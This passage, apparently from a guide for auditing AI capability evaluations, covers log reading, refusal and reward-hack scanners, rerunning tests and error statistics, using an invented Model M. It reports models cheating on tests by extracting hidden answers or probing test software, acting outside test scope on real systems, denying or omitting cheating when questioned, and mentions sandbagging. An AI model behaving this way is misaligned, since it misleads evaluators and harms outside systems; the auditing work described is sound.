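The grader for this invented suite is a program that checks whether the model has found a secret string of text. The auditor submits empty replies, lists of guesses and slightly altered versions of the correct strings, and the grader rejects them all. It accepts the correct strings with extra spaces or punctuation around them. Model M still has 63 failures on solvable tasks, and the auditor doesn't yet know how many reflect a lack of ability.

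## Reading the records of past test runs

A pass rate doesn't show why a model passed or failed each task. One model may fail a hacking task because it can't find the security flaw, and another because it refuses to look for one. The logs usually show which happened, and reading them costs much less than running the suite again.

### What a complete record contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of a run into what the model received, what it did, and what came out at the end, including the grading. Even the first part can be hard to reconstruct, because the suite, the harness and the developer's system prompt may each contribute some of the instructions. An auditor also needs records that cover the whole set of runs:

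| Part of the record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, system prompt and list of tools | Whether an action broke the rules of the task |
| Reasoning, actions, tool results and error messages | Whether the model took a shortcut, refused or met a technical fault |
| Reason the run ended | Whether the model finished, ran out of budget or crashed |
| Grader's input, criteria and decision | Whether the grader marked the work correctly |
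| Model version, code version and settings | Whether all the runs tested the same system in the same way |
| List of stopped, repeated and discarded runs | Whether the developer chose which results to report |

Error messages can matter as much as anything the model wrote. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a suite that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, so a model could tell that it was in a test.

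### Gaps and selective reporting

The auditor first counts the logs. A suite of 100 tasks with one attempt at each should produce 100 logs, and the grader's decisions in those logs should add up to the published score. The auditor then compares the logs with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as bills for computing power. If the bills show 140 runs and the developer supplied 100 logs, the auditor asks about the other 40. The auditor also checks the dates, because if one task's log is a week newer than the rest, someone probably ran that task again.

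Repeating a run can be innocent. METR launches six runs for each task in its suite, about 1,000 in all, and often has to restart some because the testing software breaks or a task needs fixing. But repeats can distort the results if a developer chooses them after seeing the scores. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If the developer runs the suite five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 25%. If the developer instead repeats only the failed tasks and counts any new successes, the model will pass about 30 tasks the first time and another 21 the second time, for a score of about 51%.

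The auditor should ask who discarded each run, why, and whether they knew the result when they discarded it. If the answer is unconvincing, the auditor can calculate the score with the discarded runs included. When logs are missing, the auditor can still work out the lowest and highest possible scores. If 10 of 100 logs are missing and the other 90 contain 30 passes, the true score is between 30% and 40%.

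Outsiders without a contract can sometimes do part of this work. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-Bench, Terminal-Bench and other prominent leaderboards have begun to publish logs alongside their scores. The researchers want developers to publish logs of their own tests too when they release a model, restricting access to anything sensitive.

### Which logs to read first

An auditor can read 100 logs in full, but probably not 1,000, especially when a single log can run to a million tokens. Which logs the auditor reads first depends on the developer's claim. If the developer claims that the model can do something, the auditor starts with successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. If the developer claims that the model can't, the auditor starts with failures that ended at the budget limit, contained tool errors, or occurred on tasks that should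 have been easy for the model.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading logs from tasks where repeated attempts had different results, and from runs that barely passed or failed. They suggest reading some logs in full and only the first and last parts of others. To understand one suspicious action, reading about five turns before and after it can be more useful than reading the whole log.

This kind of targeted reading finds problems, but it can't show how common they are. If an auditor reads the 20 shortest successes and finds that five used a shortcut, the rate among all successes could still be very low. To estimate the rate, the auditor also needs a random sample of the successes. To estimate how common refusals and technical faults are among the failures, the auditor needs a random sample of those too.

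### Seven steps, with refusals as the example

For larger collections, auditors use scanners, which automatically search logs for a pattern. A scanner can be a simple keyword search or an AI model with written instructions. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR, give seven steps for building and using one. Their example is a test with Cybench, a suite of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks.

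The first step is to define the purpose of reading the records. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust the test before they interpreted its results, so they needed to know how it worked. The models had ten attempts at each task, could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could submit as many answers as they liked. The models were told that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not explicitly that this was an evaluation.

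Next, the researchers put the logs into a searchable database with the same fields for every run, such as model, task and score. The database held 1,247 logs from four models and several capture-the-flag tests. They removed empty and incomplete runs. That is reasonable in research, but an auditor should count and classify such runs before removing any, because an incomplete run may have crashed, or somebody may have stopped it because it was going badly.

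The third step is to read some of the logs. The models had scored lower than expected, so the researchers looked at low-scoring runs and found models that refused to do key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many ways.

In the fourth step, the researchers replaced their general question with one they could answer from the logs: did the models fail because they refused? They decided to count as evidence both direct refusals, which contain a phrase such as "I cannot", and indirect refusals, in which the model changes the subject or does something irrelevant.

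Then they built a scanner by instructing an AI model to sort each log into one of four categories: the model under test made an honest attempt, refused at first but made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently and never tried. The scanner had to read whole logs because a model that refuses early may comply later. The researchers tried the scanner on ten logs, then on ten more. It sometimes started solving the task instead of classifying the log, so they made the instructions clearer.

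The sixth step is validation, which means comparing the scanner's labels with human ones. A researcher labelled a validation set by hand, and Dubois and colleagues report results for 400 samples. The scanner's four-way labels were correct 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused, its F1 score was 0.998. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged logs that really contain the behaviour, with recall, the share of logs containing the behaviour that the scanner flags:

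$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In some of the errors, the model gave up and wrote that the task was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. The researchers expanded the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. An auditor should be careful with that definition, because the task may actually be broken. The auditor can use the reference solution to check.

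The last step is to use the results. The researchers could rerun the tasks the models had refused, or test whether some tasks provoked more refusals than others. Kirgis and colleagues advise first calculating how often the behaviour appears in successful and failed runs. If almost all the reward hacking occurred in runs that failed anyway, it did little to inflate the score. The next step is to calculate the risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the behaviour divided by the success rate of runs without it.

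A low risk ratio for refusals doesn't prove that refusals caused the failures, because the tasks that provoke more refusals might also be harder to solve. Statistical controls for the task and the model help, but the best way to measure how many failures the refusals cause is to run the same tasks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### How scanner errors distort a corrected score

The refusal scanner's near-perfect results are unusual. For example, the AI models that looked for faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline raised many false alarms. Refusals are easier to recognise than faulty airline tasks, because judging whether a task is faulty requires comparing the customer's request, the airline's policy, the database and the answer key.

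Auditors therefore need to validate each scanner separately, and again whenever they change the AI model it runs on. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling logs from every category the scanner uses, including the logs it didn't flag. One careful human reviewer is enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed, but a question of judgement needs several. Kirgis and colleagues would validate the final scanner on logs that nobody used to refine it. Dubois and colleagues checked their revised refusal scanner against the same labels that had prompted the revision, which is a weaker test.

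A scanner makes fewer false claims if it has to quote the relevant part of the log. It can miss things in the middle of a very long log unless the auditor breaks the log into pieces. AI models sometimes favour their own work or that of similar models, so a model from a different developer is a safer choice for scanning.

Suppose a model has 400 successes and 40 of them used a shortcut. A scanner catches 80% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine successes, so it flags 32 shortcuts and 18 genuine successes. An auditor who subtracts all 50 will report 350 genuine successes instead of the correct 360. If people review only the 50 flagged runs and clear the 18 mistakes, the total becomes 368, which is too high because the eight missed shortcuts still count as successes.

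The auditor can correct for both errors if the validation gives reliable error rates. Let $S$ be the number of reported successes, $F$ the number the scanner flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ the share of genuine successes it wrongly flags. The estimated number of shortcuts is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{F - fS}{r - f}.$$

In the example, this is $(50 - 20)/0.75 = 40$, the true number. But $r$ is hard to estimate when shortcuts are rare. A random sample of 50 of the 350 unflagged successes would have a 29% chance of containing none of the eight missed shortcuts, in which case the auditor might wrongly conclude that the scanner had caught every shortcut.

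Missed refusals have the opposite effect. If the scanner misses them, the auditor will count them as real failures and underestimate what the model might be able to do. When an auditor is claiming that a model is below a dangerous threshold, a missed refusal is therefore worse than a false alarm.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that AI models used to check tests of AI models would themselves need checking. They reply that finding one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs well. The refusal scanner supports this, but the airline results show that it isn't always true. An auditor can avoid needing an endless series of checkers by having people check a sample and reporting the error rates.

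### Reward hacking and the score

Reading logs has changed some well-known capability estimates. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag possible reward hacks. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. As the first section described, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting reward hacks as successes.

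With a later model, the problem was too large for METR to correct. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, for example, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

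| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures can make the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes gave a result far outside the range the suite can measure.

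METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The judgement is reasonable, but the scores came from OpenAI, which developed the model.

An auditor can calculate the score all three ways and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the best solution is to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. The auditor also has to keep the wording of the instructions the same when comparing models, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

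AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, may be the largest study of cheating in cyber-attack tests. AISI gave models capture-the-flag tasks with limits on what they were allowed to do. It then used an AI scanner to search the logs for actions outside the scope of the task or against the rules. AISI revised the scanner several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases people had already found.

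All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the scanner may have missed some attempts, but that holds only if false alarms are rare. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI concluded that the details of a model's training have a large effect.

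These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much the scores were inflated. AISI reads the logs by hand before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published figures, but its reviewers could have missed some.

The models' methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it is a good reason to check the logs of broken tasks for reward hacking, even when those tasks no longer count towards the score.

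Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the log. When AISI asked models about attempted cheating, they didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged an action but said the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the actions where it attempted to cheat. Other models considered whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway. An auditor therefore has to examine what the model did and how the test environment responded, as well as the reasoning.

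CAISI has found similar behaviour. Besides the hacking answers agents copied from online write-ups, Kirgis and colleagues cite its reports of agents exploiting bugs in scoring programs and returning fixed answers to programming tasks instead of writing general solutions. Dubois and colleagues cite the same CAISI work on using scanners to find tasks with loopholes, so that testers can repair the task or restrict what the agent can do.

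Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how the model will perform elsewhere, and that a success reached through an unexpected shortcut may not do this because the shortcut may disappear when the environment changes. Some people object that such a success should still count, since finding the shortcut is itself a capability. The argument against counting it is convincing when the model looked up a published answer, because a real target wouldn't have one. It is less convincing when a model in a cyber-attack test breaks into the testing software, since real attackers don't follow rules either. The auditor should leave that kind of success out of the score for the intended task and report it separately as evidence of hacking ability.

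### Failures with other causes

Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline had nearly halved the agents' scores for repeated success. Many of the faults would have been hard to find without following the runs step by step. For instance, a tool meant to upgrade a passenger's cabin changed only the price, and the grader rejected some correct cancellations because the data was in the wrong format.

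The AI scanners followed a fixed order of questions for each failed run. The scanner first checked whether the agent had broken the airline's written policy, and then whether it had ignored the customer's instructions. The scanner looked for ambiguous instructions, or for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or the database, only if the agent had done neither. This order makes it harder to blame the test suite for an agent's mistake.

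In many agent tests, at least half of the failed tasks involve tool errors. This doesn't prove that better tools would prevent half the failures, because an agent might recover from a tool error and then fail for another reason. The research organisation Transluce provided better evidence that fixing tools helps when it raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

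Refusals have also hidden models' cyber abilities. AISI found that it had been underestimating models on one test because some refused outright and others stopped working on the task. The developer's grader would have marked both as ordinary failures.

When a run ends because the model used up its budget, the auditor has to judge whether more would have helped. If the model was still making progress, the auditor should treat the result as unknown. If it had spent its last 200 steps repeating the same failed command, a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

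### Model M's successes and failures

In the invented example, the auditor first confirms that the developer's computing bills show 100 runs, which matches the number of logs. Two reviewers then read all 94 logs from the solvable tasks without seeing each other's labels, and settle their disagreements afterwards.

Three of Model M's 31 successes were shortcuts. The harness had left the secret text where the model could read it without attacking anything. These count as failures under the audit plan, so the invented score falls from 31 to 28 out of 94, or 29.8%.

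The reviewers then classify the 63 failures. In nine, Model M refused, and in four it reached the token limit while still making progress. The other 50 look like honest attempts. If the model had solved all 13 refused and unfinished tasks, its score would have been 41 out of 94, or 43.6%.

Even that figure is below the invented developer's threshold of 50%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 54%, and the plan requires the whole interval to be below the threshold. Both scores are also based on only one attempt per task, while the agreed claim allows ten. The auditor will have to rerun the 13 tasks with the helpful-only version and a larger budget, and rerun the three shortcut tasks with the secret text properly hidden.

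## Rerunning the developer's tests

A log shows what a model did in one run, so the auditor has to rerun the test to find out whether the model would do it again. Even a rerun that reproduces the score exactly can be weak evidence of the capability, because it repeats any mistakes in the tasks and the grader. Matching scores are stronger evidence when the auditor has replaced more of the original test.

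### Same code, rebuilt code and new tasks

| What the auditor does | What agreement supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the developer's code on the same tasks | The developer reported a typical result, not an unusually high or low one | Faulty tasks or graders, contamination, a weak harness |
| Rebuilds the harness and grader from the developer's description, and uses the same tasks | The score doesn't depend on a bug or an undocumented setting in the developer's code | Faulty tasks, contamination |
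| Tests the same claim with new tasks | The result reflects the capability and not one particular set of tasks | The new tasks may have the same gaps as the old ones |

The less of the test an auditor has changed, the easier it is to explain why their score differs from the developer's. If the developer's own code gives a very different score on the same tasks, the likely explanations are chance, a changed setting or a misreported result. If the auditor rebuilt the test from the developer's description, the description may also have left out a setting, and if the auditor used new tasks, those may be harder. It therefore makes sense to start with the developer's code and replace more of the test later.

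Before rerunning any tests, the auditor can recalculate the score from the original results. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can do this for its time horizons. Recalculating can change the result. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%.

Rebuilt tests have often produced scores close to the developers' on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the published scores of eight models from different developers. The published scores ranged from 2.8 points above Epoch's to 2.7 points below, and averaged 0.7 points above. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That conclusion is reasonable for this benchmark,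 but Epoch's margins of error were wide enough that a developer could have inflated its score by four points without Epoch detecting it. The conclusion also may not extend to tests of agents, where developers have many more settings to choose.

Some benchmark owners will test a model on tasks its developer hasn't seen. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, certifies scores on its hidden datasets and has an academic panel to audit the process. Five AI developers sponsor ARC Prize's work on its latest test, so the panel's independence matters.

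### From a trial run to a full run

1. Choose the tasks. If the whole suite is too expensive, the auditor draws a random sample and doesn't tell the developer which tasks are in it until the runs are finished. The auditor also fixes the number of attempts in advance.

2. Match the settings. The auditor copies them from the original logs, because the release document may be incomplete or wrong. They include the model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning effort, token limit, safeguards and grader. The auditor records any setting that is impossible to match.

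3. Make a small trial run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check on a few tasks that the test works, the software saves the logs, and the results are roughly in the expected range. It also recommends labelling these logs so that nobody confuses them with the final ones.

4. Run the full sample without changing anything partway through. If the software crashes, the auditor repeats the run only under a rule written beforehand.

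5. Compare the results task by task. Two runs can both score 30% while succeeding on different tasks.

6. Trace the differences. The auditor reads each pair of logs side by side to find where they diverge, then changes one setting at a time to see which one accounts for the gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released optstop, a tool that could reduce the cost of rerunning tests. According to UK AISI, it keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. That is a sound reason to stop, but a match with the developer's score is not, because a running average can pass through almost any nearby figure by chance.

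The published score can also change while the auditor is working. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI altered several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra within hours of posting it. The model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cyber-attack test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but OpenAI later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. A two-point change is within that range, but it halved the hallucination rate. The auditor should save a dated copy of the score they are trying to reproduce.

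### Why honest reruns disagree

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs with identical settings can produce different answers. According to the International Network, setting the randomness to zero doesn't remove all the variation, partly because of how the provider groups requests together. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and levels of randomness, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same prompt and level of randomness.

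Epoch also traced some differences to the companies that hosted the models. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts tended to serve new models worse than established ones, which is a problem for auditors because they usually test new models.

Some requests fail altogether, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes tests on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. For a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems still had errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 10%, but it could have scored as high as 17% if those requests had gone through.

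In tests of agents, the harness often matters most. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software problems, Epoch reports that switching the harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on shared benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce scientific papers. OpenAI notes that switching the harness to Claude Code changed both the performance and the cost that the leaderboard measured on CORE-Bench.

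ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gap on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. Reasoning effort also mattered much more under the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, than under the other harness, where it scored at least 96.7% at every level. An auditor who used the wrong harness would therefore misjudge both the score and the benefit of more reasoning effort.

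Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

Test suites also change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environment and token limits in February 2026. Epoch changed all three at once, so readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the suite's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used only 477 tasks for GPT-5. Epoch calculates that its omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by much less.

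### How much difference chance can explain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model passes a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of that pass rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. A score of 30% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Calculating the interval requires the number of tasks. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the release document for GPT-6 Astra didn't give that number for OpenAI's hallucination test.

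The simple formula gives too small an error when tasks come in related groups, such as ten attacks on the same network. A model that understands the network may pass most of the ten, and one that doesn't may fail most of them. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The auditor calculates $D_c$ by subtracting the average score $\bar{s}$ from the score on each task in group $c$ and adding up the differences. These partly cancel out if the scores are unrelated, but accumulate and increase the standard error if the scores in a group tend to be above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing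 which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Repeating each task $K$ times reduces the randomness within tasks, but not the uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the suite. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n},$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of success on a task and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two attempts per task reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but even unlimited attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks are therefore not equivalent to 400 separate tasks. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because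 this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between tasks.

When two runs use the same tasks, the auditor should compare them in pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores on task $i$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar{d})^2}.$$

Pairing helps because both runs tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations for paired and clustered results.

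The auditor should also work out beforehand whether a rerun is large enough to be useful. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect, $\omega^2$ is how much the true gap between the systems varies from task to task, and the other two terms measure the randomness within tasks for systems $A$ and $B$. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the two $z$ values sum to 2.8. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 questions. In another, a 198-question test can detect a gap of 13.2 points if each system attempts each question once, or 7.5 points if each system attempts each question ten times.

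If the model and settings are the same in both runs, $\omega^2$ is zero and only the randomness within tasks remains. The auditor can reduce only their own share of that randomness. If the developer tried each task once, $K_A$ stays at 1 no matter how often the auditor repeats the test.

A very small rerun will rarely find a significant difference even if the scores do differ, so an insignificant difference doesn't prove that they agree. To confirm a score, the auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of equivalence test, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. An auditor can run a null test by comparing pairs of runs from the same model. If the method reports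 a significant gap more often than its stated false alarm rate, something is wrong with it.

### The o3 gap on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch, which created the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and found that the model solved about 10%. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the earlier version of the benchmark and Epoch used the 290 in the later one, the standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The 15-point gap is then about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very poor explanation.

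Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI also confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's original results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

There is therefore little reason to think OpenAI invented the 25% figure, but the figure was a poor guide to the product customers received. The published results don't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, an auditor would have needed to run the preview and the released model on the same problems with both harnesses. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to some of the problems, so the auditor would also have wanted separate scores for the problems OpenAI had not seen.

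Anyone repeating the test now would need an archived copy of the old version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A new score for o3 on the corrected version would be more accurate, but it would not show whether either old score was right for the test as it was then.

### METR's change of software

METR handled a similar problem better when it produced Time Horizon 1.1. It was changing its tasks while also switching from Vivaria, its own testing software, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and compared the scores task by task.

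GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. But o3's disadvantage with Inspect did not persist on the new tasks, where the estimates were 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the old tasks, but METR found no significant difference between its task scores.

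METR also reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test of agreement, because those intervals allow for an entirely different selection of tasks, while much of the suite had stayed the same. Small changes in individual models' scores can also add up to a large change in the trend. When METR re-estimated 14 models, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An auditor checking a claim about the pace of progress would therefore need to recalculate the trend even if every model's score appeared to agree.

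### New tests for Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The two government institutes chose their own tests and did not compare the results with Moonshot's scores, so the assessment is evidence about the model's cyber capabilities, not about the accuracy of Moonshot's reporting. They could run only a limited selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

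One was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). If these were simple pass rates, each would have a standard error of about seven points, so an eight-point lead could easily be due to chance. The suite gives partial credit, and comparing the two models task by task would probably narrow the uncertainty, but the size of the lead would still be unclear. Kimi K3 was much further behind the leading models. It never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

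The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. One success shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network of this kind, but ten attempts are too few for a good estimate of how often it would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. The network also had no active defenders, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended company.

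### Running dangerous tests safely

Rerunning a cyber-attack test can mean giving a capable model hacking tools and removing its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outside evaluators' tests had reached the public internet. Neither incident involved the models' ordinary public configurations.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, models had internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. They were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the instructions didn't explain how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models acted outside the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real external accounts and services while trying to complete the task, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after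 the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The other incident happened at Irregular, a security testing company. Its models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

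OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it decides on internet access, and what it expects for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a run. An auditor should settle the same points with the developer before the trial run. It is safest to block internet access by default and confirm from inside the test environment that the block works. The auditor should also give fictional targets names that nobody can register, issue temporary credentials that work only inside the test, and have someone watch the run who can stop it immediately.

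These precautions can conflict with matching the developer's settings. If the original test allowed internet access and the rerun doesn't, the model may score lower because it can't download a tool. The auditor can put copies of the necessary tools inside the test environment, but should still report the change.

### Model M's rerun

In the invented example, the auditor sets aside the three tasks that Model M passed by a shortcut, because the harness needs repairing before anyone runs them again. The auditor then draws 50 of the other solvable tasks at random and gives the released model one attempt at each, with the developer's harness, token limit and safeguards. On these 50 tasks, the developer's run had 15 successes and the rerun has 21:

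| | Rerun solved | Rerun failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Developer's run failed | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |

The two runs agree on 38 tasks, which give no information about which run did better. On the other 12, only one run succeeded. If nothing but chance separates the runs, each of these 12 successes was equally likely to fall in either one, like a coin toss. The probability that three or fewer fall in the developer's run is

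$$\frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{3}}{2^{12}} = \frac{1+12+66+220}{4096} = 0.073.$$

An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the auditor doubles this probability to get a p-value of about 0.15. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, which is too often to conclude that the developer's score was wrong.

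The rerun doesn't confirm the invented score either. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 6.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 25 points. Given how often the two runs disagreed, a rerun of 50 tasks had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 19 points or more. The auditor reads the logs for the 12 tasks where the runs disagreed and finds that both runs used the same settings and had no technical faults.

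Even if the auditor reran all 94 tasks indefinitely, the difference would still have a margin of error of about seven points, because the invented developer tried each task only once. It would be more useful to test whether Model M can solve a task within ten attempts, which is what the agreed claim is about. Model M has already solved 24 of the 50 sampled tasks (48%) within two attempts.

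## Finding out whether the model can do more than it showed

A rerun in the developer's setup repeats any weakness in that setup. If the tools were poor or the budget was small, the model will score badly every time, even if it could do much better. This is weak elicitation, and the remedy is to build a better setup. A model can also score badly because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and better tools may then make no difference.

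### Ways to raise a score

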